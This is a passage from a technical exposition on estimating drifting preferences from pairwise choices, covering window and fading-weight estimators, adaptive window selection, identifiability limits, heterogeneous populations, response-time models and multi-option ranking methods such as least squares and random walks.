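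The average age of the data is then (m - 1)/2 for both methods, so under steady drift they have the same lag as well as the same sampling error, apart from a small effect of the sigmoid's curvature.

They differ after a jump. This table shows the drift error after the utility drops from 0.4 to -0.4, with τ = 1:

| Choices since the drop | Window of 100 | Fading weights, γ = 0.980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
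| 25 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.02 |

Fading weights adjust faster at first because the newest choices count most. After about 80 choices the window gives the more accurate estimate, and after 100 it no longer contains any choices made under the old utility. The total errors over all rounds are almost equal, but the sum of the squared errors is about a quarter lower with fading weights, so they have a slight advantage if large errors are especially harmful.

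The literature doesn't clearly favor a window or fading weights either. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020), which covers logistic models, finds regret guarantees of the same form for both. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that the window did slightly better in the original bandit experiments. It also lists as an advantage that a window needs no data older than m rounds. But fading weights need even less storage, because the developer keeps only two running totals per option, the weighted wins and the weights.

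If the developer knows when a jump happened, for example because the provider announced a new version of an AI judge, neither method is necessary. It is better to discard the old judge's choices and start again.

### Choosing a window for jumps

*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) calls windows and fading weights passively adaptive, because the developer fixes the rate of forgetting in advance. The paper gives a window of 2√(T log(T)/J) for bandits whose values jump J times in T rounds, where J is known.

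*Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) instead sets the window to the average length of a stable period times an adjustable factor. According to the paper, too short a window gives noisy, unstable estimates.

A window as long as a whole stable period is too long for estimating utilities. Suppose the utility jumps between 0.4 and -0.4 four times in 10,000 choices, at equal intervals, with τ = 1. Each stable period lasts 2,000 choices, so after the first jump, a window of 2,000 almost always includes choices made before the latest jump. The average sampling and drift errors, added over the record, total about 3,560 for this window, compared with about 1,400 for the best fixed window of 290. The square-root rule gives a window of 303, very close to the best.

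### When the drift is unknown

All these rules require some advance knowledge of the drift. A developer with a long record of choices can instead test each window by predicting every past choice from the choices before it, then keep the window that gives the best predictions. Bong and colleagues choose the width of their kernel similarly, by leaving out one comparison at a time and predicting it from the others, which can include later comparisons.

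Replaying takes a lot of data because single choices are noisy. In the example with 200 choices a day, it takes roughly 9,000 choices for the difference in squared prediction error between a window of 4,300 and one of 16,000 to reach two standard errors. Replaying also finds the window that was best on average in the past, which may not be the best one now.

Another approach compares windows of different lengths that all end today. It starts with the most recent choice and keeps doubling the window. If the estimates from the shorter and longer windows agree up to sampling error, the longer window is safe to use. If they disagree, the older choices probably come from different utilities, so the procedure stops and keeps the shorter window.

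The following rule provably works even when the drift is unknown. Let s_r be the limit on the sampling error for a window of r choices, chosen so that the limits for all windows hold simultaneously, and let D_r be the drift term. The rule accepts a longer window only if its estimate differs from that of every shorter window r' by at most 4s_r'.

Let R be the longest window on the list whose drift term is no larger than its sampling limit. Every window up to R has an error of at most twice its own sampling limit, so these windows all pass the test and the procedure doesn't stop before R. If it continues to a longer window, that window's estimate is within 4s_R of the estimate from R, which is within 2s_R of the truth. The final error is therefore at most 6s_R.

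Windows on the list that are shorter than the chosen one have sampling limits larger than s_R, and longer ones have drift terms larger than s_R/√2. The bound for the window chosen from the data is therefore at most 6√2, or about 8.5, times the best bound for any window on the list.

### Adaptive methods for general distributions

In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) prove a guarantee of this kind for many learning problems, including classification and linear regression. They assume that the observations are independent but may each come from a different distribution. Their algorithm compares each window only with the one twice as long, and stops when the two differ by more than four times a sampling limit.

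With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible sum of a window's sampling error and the largest distance between today's distribution and any other in that window. As with Theorem 6.1, using the largest distance instead of the sum of all changes gives a tighter bound when the distribution fluctuates within a narrow band. Trying several windows adds a small term that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the window length.

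In theory, not knowing the drift increases the error very little. If nothing changed, the guarantee is almost as good as for a method that knows this and uses all the data. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a lower bound for classification. For some sequence of distributions, even a method that knows in advance how far they may have moved has an error of the same order with probability at least 1/8.

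The constants in their formula are large enough to matter in practice. For the win rate of one option, with δ = 0.05, the threshold for comparing the last 4,096 choices with the last 8,192 is about 0.26. At τ = 1, all choice probabilities lie between 0.269 and 0.731. Because the shorter window is half of the longer one, their average probabilities can differ by at most 0.23. Even if the option had gone from the worst possible utility to the best, the test would almost certainly not stop at this comparison.

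A developer will probably prefer a lower threshold, based on the standard error. Near even odds and at τ = 1, the difference between the estimates from r and 2r choices has a standard error of about √(2/r). Suppose the utility has risen steadily to 0.4, by 10⁻⁵ per choice:

| Window r | Average estimate | Average change when the window doubles | Two standard errors | Three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
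| 2,048 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| 4,096 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0.044 | 0.066 |
| 8,192 | 0.359 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| 16,384 | 0.318 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.033 |

With a threshold of two standard errors, the procedure usually stops at 8,192 choices, where the typical error is 0.047. With three, it usually continues to 16,384, where the error is 0.083. The best window would have given an error of 0.037. But if the utility never changed, the procedure would stop too early over six comparisons about 24% of the time with a threshold of two, and less than 2% of the time with a threshold of three.

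Mazzetto and Upfal acknowledge that their sampling limit can be loose because it ignores the actual distribution. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) calculates the limit from the data instead. This should help most when win rates are one-sided, because they then vary less by chance.

### Changes that the comparison misses

An adaptive window can limit the error from drift without measuring the drift. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* explains that the drift error can't be estimated from the data when there is only one observation from each distribution. So the developer can choose a window but can't compute an error bar that includes drift, unless they assume something about how fast tastes change. If many users choose on the same day and the utilities stay constant during that day, the developer can estimate the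 drift between days by comparing them.

A recent jump also can't be detected right away. After a drop from 0.4 to -0.4, it takes about 50 new choices for the expected difference between two windows to reach two standard errors, and about 110 to reach three. A service that collects 200 choices a day gets that many in about 6 to 13 hours, but a developer who collects one a day needs two to four months. Detecting a drop a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many choices.

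Some changes in utility cannot be detected from the choices. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the utility to 0.4 or -0.4 each day, and one user makes one choice a day. The choices are then independent and go either way with probability one half, exactly as they would if the utility were always 0. The estimates from different windows differ only by sampling error, so the procedure usually chooses a long window and returns an estimate close to 0, which is wrong by about 0.4 every day.

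## When utilities change too fast to recover

In the coin-toss example, the estimate still matches the average utility, which is 0, but only because the example is symmetric. In general, fast changes also keep us from recovering the average utility, so we can't even tell which option was better overall.

### The average of sigmoids is not the sigmoid of the average

With unlimited choices, Algorithm 1 returns the sigmoid-average utility u*, which can differ from the mean utility. In the earlier example, where half the utilities were 0.8 and half were 0, with τ = 0.25, u* was 0.25 and the mean was 0.4. An option with a constant utility of 0.4 would have won 83% of the time, instead of the 73% in the example.

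We can approximate the gap for any mixture of utilities. Let ū be their mean, Var their variance and p = sig(ū/τ). If we expand the sigmoid around ū, the linear term averages to zero, because deviations above and below the mean cancel. The next term remains:

average of sig(u/τ) ≈ p + p(1 - p)(1 - 2p) × Var/(2τ²).

Dividing the extra term by the slope of the curve, p(1 - p)/τ, turns it into a utility:

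u* - ū ≈ (1 - 2p) × Var/(2τ).

The gap is negative for an option that usually wins and positive for one that usually loses. When an option usually wins, its win rate is only slightly higher on a day of very high utility than on a day of high utility, so the day of very high utility gets too little weight.

In the example, the formula gives a gap of -0.21, while the true gap is -0.15. With the same utilities at τ = 1, the formula gives -0.016 and the true gap is -0.015, so the formula is accurate when the utilities vary little compared with τ.

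This gap is small when utilities drift slowly. If a utility moves steadily by D within the window, its variance there is D²/12, and the lag of about D/2 usually matters much more. When a utility fluctuates fast, its variance within the window stays large however short we make the window. If that variance is large enough compared with τ, u* and the mean can have opposite signs.

### Two sequences with the same choices

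Liu and colleagues use this effect to prove their Theorem 5.1. They construct two sequences of utilities for one option, at τ = 0.1, with the other option fixed at 0. Each day, an independent random draw picks one of two utilities:

| | First sequence | Second sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower utility | -0.5, with probability 4/13 | -0.02, with probability about 0.58 |
| Higher utility | 0.15, with probability 9/13 | 0.1, with probability about 0.42 |
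| Win probabilities at these utilities | 0.007 and 0.818 | 0.450 and 0.731 |
| Average utility | -0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average win probability | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Inverted estimate | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Suppose the option is the concise style. On average, users would be better off with the detailed style in the first sequence and the concise style in the second. But in both sequences, each day's choice independently favours the concise style with probability 0.568. Any given record of choices is therefore as likely under one sequence as under the other, so no method can tell them apart, however long the record.

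The estimate is nearly right for the second sequence and has the wrong sign for the first. On the bad days in the first sequence, the concise style loses 99.3% of the time. If it were twice as bad on those days, it would lose 99.995% of the time, so the choices barely reflect how bad it is.

### Why regret keeps growing

As before, regret compares a learner with the best single option. Over T rounds, the formula is

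regret = max over options a of [u_1(a) + ... + u_T(a)] - (the learner's total utility).

A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per round then goes to zero.

Suppose a learner shows the concise style in a fraction x of the rounds, on average. The two sequences produce the same choices, so x is the same under both. Under the first, the learner loses 0.05 whenever it shows the concise style, so its expected regret is at least 0.05xT. Under the second, it loses 0.03 whenever it doesn't, so its expected regret is at least 0.03(1 - x)T. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at x ≈ 0.38, where both are about 0.019T.

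Theorem 5.1 covers every temperature up to 0.1, although the proof uses only τ = 0.1. For a lower temperature, we can multiply all the utilities by τ/0.1, which leaves the choices unchanged and reduces the regret per round by the same factor.

Higher temperatures don't remove the problem. At τ = 1, let the concise style have utility -1 on about 35% of days and 0.5 on the rest. Its average utility is about -0.02, but users choose it exactly half the time. If we reverse the signs of all the utilities, the average becomes 0.02 and users still choose it half the time. So any learner has regret of at least 0.01 per round in one of the two cases.

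### Why bounded total variation helps

The utility changes by an average of 0.28 per round in the first sequence and 0.06 in the second. The total variation P_T of each sequence therefore grows in proportion to T. If P_T grows more slowly than T, large changes must become rare, and the utilities within most windows are close together. The inverse sigmoid then approximately recovers each utility, and the learner can add up the estimates.

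Whether a developer can recover the utilities depends on their order. Suppose the concise style had a utility of -0.5 for four months and then 0.15 for nine. With enough choices, the developer would see win rates of 0.7% and 82%, recover both utilities and calculate the correct average of -0.05. If the same days were shuffled, the developer would see only the overall win rate of 57%.

Bounded variation is sufficient for recovering the utilities, but not always necessary. If the bad days are the ones when users ask for code, the developer can estimate utilities separately for the two kinds of day, however often they alternate. Theorem 5.1 assumes the learner has no information about which kind of day it is.

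### How wrong the average can be

The next table shows which average utilities are compatible with a win rate of 60%, if the individual utilities can vary in any way between -1 and 1:

| τ | Estimate | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | -0.19 | 0.46 |

At τ = 1, the average in our running example can differ from the estimate by at most 0.04, because the sigmoid is nearly straight over the whole range. At τ = 0.1, the choices don't determine whether the average is positive. The lowest average consistent with the choices occurs when the option has utility -1 about 35% of the time and 0.24 the rest of the time.

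### Populations with different tastes

The same arithmetic applies if nobody's taste changes but people differ. Suppose 4 in 13 users value the concise style at -0.5 and the rest value it at 0.15, again with τ = 0.1. If each choice comes from a new user, the concise style wins 56.8% of the time. The estimate is then 0.027, although the style's average utility across users is -0.05.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by the ratio between the highest average utility available and the average utility that a method achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the distortion. For utilities between 0 and 1, many options and one comparison per user, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

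(1/(2τ)) × (1 + e^(-1/τ))/(1 - e^(-1/τ)).

This is 1.08 at τ = 1 and 5.0 at τ = 0.1. In their construction, a small minority loves one option and everyone else slightly prefers the others. At τ = 0.1, 9% of users could value that option at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 91% value it at 0 and all others at 0.02. Users then split almost evenly on every pair, and a small adjustment makes the split exact. The minority's favorite has an average utility of 0.09, about five times that of any other option, but no method can find it except by luck.

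A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves this bound. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no option beats the random pick more than half the time. Standard reward learning can have about twice this distortion at low temperatures. It ranks options by Borda count, the share of an option's comparisons that it wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that the same ranking underlies direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

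According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), we can still learn the probability, for each pair, that one option beats the other. A Bradley–Terry model can't always represent these probabilities. Suppose half the users prefer A to B with log odds of 3 and are indifferent between B and C, while the other half are indifferent between A and B and prefer B to C with log odds of 3. Overall, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these two win rates, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but A actually beats C 95% of the time. A mismatch like this can be a sign that tastes are mixed, though random answers and other violations of the model can also cause one.

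If the developer wants to know which style users pick more often, the pooled win rate is already the right measure. The average utility also counts how strongly users feel, but this requires a utility of 0.5 to represent the same strength of preference for every user, and pairwise choices can't show whether it does.

### Asking the same person again

An even split can mean that everyone is choosing at random, that half the users firmly prefer one style and half the other, or that users have no preference and click something because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases.

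One proposed change is to add a "no preference" button, which shows how many users are indifferent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes an argument for three-way answers, because two-way answers can mix up hidden subgroups. Another proposal is to ask some people the same question twice. If people differ in stable ways, two answers from the same person agree more often than answers from two different people. The gap between these agreement rates can be used to estimate the variance of the choice probabilities across people.

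This is enough to distinguish our two sequences if we treat them as populations. In both, two randomly chosen users disagree 49% of the time, but a user who answers twice gives different answers 21% of the time in the first population and 45% in the second. This assumes the two answers are independent given the user's taste, which is doubtful if users remember what they chose.

Two answers per person are not enough, in general, to determine the average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain why. With d answers per person, the probability of any pattern of wins and losses is a polynomial of degree at most d in that person's win probability p. The data therefore determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. Utility is the log odds of p, which is not a polynomial in p, so two populations can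 match in all these averages while their average utilities have opposite signs.

The mismatch shrinks quickly as d grows. Aiyer and Shao show that ranking options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ requires order log(1/Δ) answers per person, and that this many is enough. Estimating each person's utility with clipping and then averaging the estimates requires more, order 1/Δ² answers per person, because clipping adds a bias that shrinks only like 1/√d.

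One of their better estimators replaces the log odds with a difference of harmonic numbers. If a person picks the option w times out of d, their estimated utility is

τ × [H(w) - H(d - w)], where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

The expected value of this estimate is

τ × [(p - q) + (p² - q²)/2 + ... + (p^d - q^d)/d], where q = 1 - p.

The infinite sum equals τ log(p/q), the true utility. Stopping after d terms causes a bias that shrinks exponentially as d grows. At τ = 1, ten answers per person keep the bias below 0.01 for any utility between -1 and 1.

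At low temperatures, the bias shrinks exponentially but slowly. For the population with an average utility of -0.05 at τ = 0.1, the estimator's expected value is 0.013 with ten answers per person, which still has the wrong sign. With 20 answers it is -0.003, and it takes about 300 to come within 0.002 of the truth. Aiyer and Shao hold the temperature fixed in their analysis, so their log(1/Δ) doesn't reflect the extra answers needed at low temperatures.

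Another of their estimators reduces the number of answers needed by drawing a random number of comparisons for each person. The number is usually small, and it gives later comparisons extra weight to make up for how rarely they occur. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the estimator averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person. Some people still have to answer many times, which could be difficult on a site like Chatbot Arena. Its January 2024 data contained about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

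The same estimators work for utilities that change every day if many users choose on the same day and share that day's utility. The developer then treats each day as a person. Repetition is even easier with AI judges, because the developer can run a judge several times on the same pair without it remembering its earlier verdicts.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains this by assuming that a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. The total starts at 0 and changes at an average rate v, the utility difference, with random fluctuations. The person chooses one option if the total reaches b and the other if it reaches -b.

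If we ignore the timing, this is the logistic choice model with τ = 1/(2b). The average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh(x) = (e^x - e^(-x))/(e^x + e^(-x)). At τ = 0.1, b is 5 and the average times for our two sequences, in the model's own units, are as follows:

| Utility difference | Average decision time |
|---|---|
| -0.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.15 | 21.2 |
| -0.02 | 24.9 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 |

The overall average is 17.7 for the first sequence and 24.2 for the second, so a developer who recorded response times could tell the two sequences apart.

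Recovering the average utility requires more care. In the drift-diffusion model, the average choice (counted as 1 or -1) divided by the average time equals v/b for a single chooser. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, build an estimator on this ratio and test it on people who choose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. After training on 100 choices per person, it mispredicts about 6% of their other choices and does better than a model that uses choices alone.

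For a mixed population, the ratio gives too much weight to slow, undecided people. In our first sequence, it gives a utility of 0.038, even further from -0.05 than the estimate from choices alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting each choice into an unbiased estimate of that person's utility difference. The estimate has the sign of the choice, and its size depends on the response time t. For fast choices, the size is about b/t - 1/b. With b = 5, a choice after 5 time units counts as 0.80, one after 10 as 0.30 and one after 20 as 0.07. Because each estimate is unbiased, their average converges to the population's average utility, even if each person chooses only once.

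The method can estimate b from how often very fast responses occur, so b doesn't have to be known in advance. But everyone must share the same b, and utility differences must be bounded or at least rarely extreme. In a test on 98 people and 13,793 choices between rewards, Echenique and colleagues compared the direction of the estimated preferences with an average of separate fits for each person. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without them, so response times improved an estimate that was already close.

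Response times also help distinguish careless clicking from a change in taste, a problem raised in the first section. Suppose the concise style's win rate falls from 60% to 55% at τ = 1. If its utility has halved, the model predicts that decisions take about 1% longer. If users have instead become careless and b has halved, decisions take about 75% less time.

For language models, the main difficulty is reading time. A user who compares two long answers may spend most of the time reading, and the developer has to subtract that time before applying the model. Cautious people also take longer than hasty ones with the same preferences, which violates the assumption of a shared b. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of preference strength when training reward models, and notes that the relationship is complex. AI judges don't have response times of this kind, so it is better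 to run them repeatedly.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make a stronger claim for response times. They argue that a reward model can't adapt correctly to a new person from that person's choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer that averages a person's choices and applies a fixed linear map to the result. The average is a nonlinear function of the utilities, which a linear map can't invert. Fitting the logistic model does invert it for one person with stable tastes, so the theorem describes a limit of this simplified architecture rather than of choice data.

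### Choosers who judge the running average

The obstacle also disappears if the chooser averages the utilities. Suppose a user ranks the styles by how well each has served them on average so far. In the first sequence, the concise style's running average approaches -0.05, so its win probability approaches 38%. In the second, its win probability approaches 58%. The user now averages the utilities before they enter the sigmoid, so the two sequences no longer produce the same choices.

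The running average drifts slowly, by at most 2/t in round t. A learner also needs this average for low regret, because the best single option in hindsight is the one with the highest average. In Theorem 7.2, Liu and colleagues prove that regret can then grow more slowly than T even if total variation is unlimited. They assume that the user ranks every option in every round, that τ is constant, and that small changes in the learner's estimates cause only small changes in its strategy.

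A developer could try to get this kind of feedback by asking users which style has been better overall instead of which answer they prefer today. Their responses depend on how accurately they remember, and they don't reveal today's utility. We could in principle calculate today's utility from the last two running averages, but in round 400 an error of 0.01 in each average could produce an error of about 8 in the calculated utility.

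Very low temperatures bring the problem back, because the choices then reveal only which option is ahead on average. A style with a large lead may have been getting worse for months while users still rank it first, so the learner can't tell whether the lead is growing or shrinking. Theorem 5.3 shows that regret can then be proportional to T, up to logarithmic factors, even if users rank every option. But the theorem requires the temperature τ to be at most of order 1/(T log T). For 400 rounds, the proof requires a temperature of about 0.0001, far lower than we would expect from people.

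Theorem 5.4 is more relevant in practice. It covers users who remember only the answers they were shown, and applies at temperatures of order 1/log T, which fall much more slowly as the record grows. Suppose the detailed style was mediocre at first and the assistant now rarely shows it. If it then improves, users still judge it mostly by the old answers. In the proof, one option improves to a utility of 0.4 while its rival stays at 0.2. Because the improved option is shown so rarely, users remember it as worth about 0.13 and its rival as worth about 0.16. At a low enough temperature, they keep ranking the rival first, just as they would if the option had never improved. The learner could show the option more often to check whether it has improved, but if it hasn't, doing so would add regret in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a constant temperature would be enough to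 avoid this without a limit on total variation.

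## Estimators that use every comparison

Algorithm 1 learns about an option only from its comparisons with the reference option. If each option appears in a round with probability p, independently of the others, both appear in only a fraction p² of rounds, or 9% when p = 0.3. The algorithm also ignores every comparison between two other options. With ten styles and equally many comparisons for each pair, these make up 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80% of the data.

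Suppose the developer has collected these comparisons:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first style | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise against bulleted | 400 | 240 | 0.405 |
| Bulleted against detailed | 400 | 220 | 0.201 |
| Concise against detailed | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Let τ = 1, so that log odds are utilities, and assume for now that tastes stay constant. With the detailed style as the reference option, Algorithm 1 uses the 20 direct comparisons to estimate the concise style's utility as 0, with a standard error of 0.45. The other 800 comparisons give an estimate of 0.405 + 0.201 = 0.606, with a standard error of 0.14.

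In this example, the developer could make the bulleted style the reference option, because users often compare it with both of the others. With many options, users may not compare any single one with all the others often enough for it to serve as the reference.

### Least squares on the log odds

The most direct way to combine the comparisons is to invert the win rate of every pair and find the utilities that best fit all the log odds together:

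1. For each pair, calculate the win rate p̂ from its n comparisons and apply the inverse sigmoid.
2. Give the pair the weight np̂(1 - p̂), which is one over the approximate variance of its log odds.
3. Choose the utilities that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the fitted and observed log odds.

The weights in the example are 96, 99 and 5. Let a be the utility of the concise style and b that of the bulleted style, with the detailed style at 0. We minimise

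96(a - b - 0.405)² + 99(b - 0.201)² + 5a².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

101a - 96b = 38.9 and -96a + 195b = -19.1.

The solution is a = 0.55 and b = 0.17. The standard error of a is 0.14, a third of what Algorithm 1 achieves.

Variances combine the way resistances do in an electrical network. They add along a chain of comparisons, and when two chains connect the same options, their precisions (one over the variance) add. The chain through the bulleted style has a precision of 48.7 and the direct comparisons have a precision of 5, so the estimate of a is much closer to 0.606 than to 0.

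The benefit of using every comparison grows with the number of options. If N options are close in value and each pair has the same number of comparisons, using all pairs divides the variance of each estimated difference by N/2, compared with using only that pair's comparisons. This makes no difference with two options, and with ten it is equivalent to having five times as much data.

The fit also tests the logistic model. The direct and indirect estimates of a differ by 0.61, which is 1.3 standard errors of the difference, so chance could easily explain it. A much larger gap would suggest random answers, mixed tastes or another violation of the model.

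Least squares requires a connected comparison graph, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every option to every other. Otherwise, the data don't determine how the utilities in one group of options compare with those in another. The calculation takes little compute because it only requires solving N - 1 linear equations. Pairs in which one option won every comparison have infinite log odds, so the developer has to either apply the half-count correction or leave those pairs out.

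Indirect comparisons are riskier when utilities change. Suppose users compared the bulleted and detailed styles before an update that raised the bulleted style's utility by 0.3, and compared the concise and bulleted styles after it. Chaining these comparisons underestimates the concise style's utility relative to the detailed style's by 0.3, although neither utility changed. Direct comparisons of the concise and detailed styles would not have this error. The comparisons in a chain should therefore come from about the same time.

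### Translation synchronization

We can track changing utilities by fitting a separate set for each day and penalising large changes from one day to the next. Araya, Karlé and Tyagi (2022) analyse this method in *Dynamic Ranking and Translation Synchronization*. Translation synchronization is the problem of recovering numbers from noisy measurements of their differences, as in synchronising clocks in a network.

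Their estimator minimises the sum of two terms:

- the squared differences between fitted and observed log odds, added over all days and pairs;
- λ times the squared day-to-day changes in the fitted utility differences, added over all days and all pairs of options.

If λ is 0, each day stands alone and the estimates are noisy. If λ is very large, the fitted utilities hardly change. For two options and a long record with equally many choices each day, we can work out what the penalty does to today's estimate. It becomes an average of the daily log odds with exponentially fading weights, and

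λ = (m² - 1)/4

gives it the same sampling error as a window of m days. A window of 100 days corresponds to λ of about 2,500.

Araya and colleagues measure drift by S_T, the sum of the squared changes. Unlike the total variation P_T, S_T distinguishes a slow drift from a jump. The slow decline in the first section has S_T = 0.0016, the sudden drop has 0.64 and the daily fluctuation has 256. The penalty is also lower when the estimate spreads a jump over several days. Ten steps of 0.08 add a tenth as much to the penalty as one step of 0.8, so the fitted utilities will show a sudden change in an AI judge as a gradual one.

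Their Theorem A bounds the total squared error over T days by a quantity of order T^(4/5) S_T^(1/5). They also propose a projection method, which solves the least-squares problem separately for each day and then keeps only the slowly varying part of the results. This method has a better bound, of order T^(2/3) S_T^(1/3). The penalised fit achieves the same order if the developer compares the same pairs every day. When utilities change smoothly over a fixed period, S_T is of order 1/T, and the typical error is of the familiar order T^(-1/3).

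Both theorems assume that each day's comparison graph is connected. This condition is demanding, but it may be needed only for the proofs, because the error also shrinks in simulations where individual days have disconnected graphs. The penalised estimate is unique as long as all the days' comparisons together connect the options.

The bigger problem for pairwise choices is that this method converts win rates to log odds before averaging over time. The theorems assume zero-mean noise, and Araya and colleagues note that log odds calculated from choices don't satisfy this. With 20 choices per pair per day and a win probability of 0.9, the formula from the section on computing the estimate gives a bias of 0.22, which smoothing over more days doesn't remove. The half-count correction reduces it to about 0.02, but with one choice a day the method makes little sense. In that case, the developer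 should pool each pair's choices over a window before doing the least-squares fit.

### Kernel-smoothed maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood can use single choices because it doesn't require inverting each pair's win rate. In the three-style example, it gives the same utilities as least squares to two decimal places.

Bong and colleagues extend it to changing utilities. To estimate the utilities at a given time, they add up the wins in each pair, giving each win a weight that depends on its distance from that time. They then fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to these weighted counts and rank the options by their fitted scores. With two options and equal weights inside a window, the result is exactly Algorithm 1 without clipping. Son and colleagues also weight the likelihood by age in their discounted preference training for language models.

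A finite and unique solution exists if, however we split the options into two groups, some option in the first group has beaten some option in the second. With two options, each must have won at least once. The condition applies to the weighted counts, not to each day's data, so an option can miss several days and still get an estimate. Bong and colleagues use weights that never reach zero, so even one loss, however long ago, prevents an infinite estimate.

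They prove that with N options and more than T comparisons per pair, the condition holds at every time with probability at least

1 - 4N exp(-NTq/2),

where q is the lowest win probability of any option against any other. With ten options and q = 0.05, 20 comparisons per pair guarantee a probability of at least 73%, and 40 guarantee 99.8%.

A finite estimate can still be inaccurate. Their error bound has the form

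48M(δ + Ch),

where h is the width of the weights in time and C is a constant. M is the largest odds between any two options, and δ measures how unevenly the comparisons are spread. On our scale from -1 to 1, M can be as large as e^(2/τ), which is 7.4 at τ = 1 and about 55 at τ = 0.5.

The bound holds only if its right-hand side is below 1/3. In the three-style example, δ alone is 0.90, because 95% of the concise style's comparisons are with the bulleted style. The theorem therefore does not apply to this case, although the estimator handles it well. When comparisons are evenly spread, the theorem shows that having ten times as many options, with the same number of comparisons per pair, cuts the error by about half, apart from a logarithmic factor, because each option has more opponents.

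This analysis doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model is true. If the model is false, the bound limits how far the estimates are from the utilities that best fit the true win probabilities. Those utilities still give the developer a sensible summary, although the differences between them may not match the win rates of individual pairs.

This approach requires solving a nonlinear optimisation problem for each time of interest. A computer can do this almost instantly for a handful of styles, but the computing time matters more with thousands of options and constant updates.

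### Random walks

Spectral methods replace the optimisation with a random walk between options. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) introduced the version that most later work builds on. From the current option, the walk picks another at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons between the two that the other option won. It therefore spends more time at options that win often, especially against other strong options. The long-run share of time it spends at each option is called the stationary distribution.

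To see why this recovers the utilities, write w_i = exp(u_i/τ) for the weight of option i. With the true win probabilities, the walk moves from i to j at a rate proportional to w_j/(w_i + w_j). If it spends a share of time proportional to w_i at each option i, the flow from i to j is proportional to

w_i × w_j/(w_i + w_j).

The flow from j to i is the same, so these shares are stable. The utility of an option is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its share to the reference option's share.

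Negahban and colleagues assume the same number of comparisons for every pair, and with unequal numbers the choice of rates is important. Here are the estimates for the three-style example:

| Method | Concise | Bulleted |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Weighted least squares | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Random walk using win rates | 0.19 | -0.01 |
| Random walk using numbers of wins | 0.55 | 0.17 |

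A walk based on win rates gives the 20 comparisons between concise and detailed as much influence as the 400 in each of the other pairs. It places the bulleted style slightly below the detailed one, even though bulleted beat detailed in 220 of their 400 comparisons. If the walk's transition rates are proportional to the number of wins instead, the flows still balance under the true probabilities, and the problem almost disappears.

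Negahban and colleagues found that the random walk was as accurate as maximum likelihood on data simulated from the Bradley–Terry model. Their theory requires the comparison graph to have no severe bottlenecks. If only a few comparisons connect two groups of options, the walk rarely crosses between them, and small errors in those comparisons shift all the estimates in one group relative to the other.

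There are two versions for changing utilities. Karlé and Tyagi average each pair's win rate over nearby times and run the walk on the result. Only the combined graph for those times has to be connected. Under their assumptions about which pairs appear, the method achieves the T^(-1/3) rate. In *Dynamic Ranking and Translation-Synchronization on Dynamic Graphs* (2024), Karlé tests it on American football results from 2011 to 2015. Its rankings agreed with Elo's about as well as the maximum likelihood rankings did, and its estimated strengths agreed much better. Elo is also an estimator, so agreement with it is not evidence of accuracy.

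Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, use a kernel, so that the weight of a comparison decreases smoothly with its distance in time. For smoother utilities and M comparisons per pair, their error is of order

√(1/(NMh)) + h²,

where h is the width of the kernel. The best width gives an error of order (NM)^(-2/5), which shrinks faster than the T^(-1/3) rate. However, this result is for times inside the record. For today's utility there are no later comparisons to cancel the lag, and the drift error of a simple average is again of order h.

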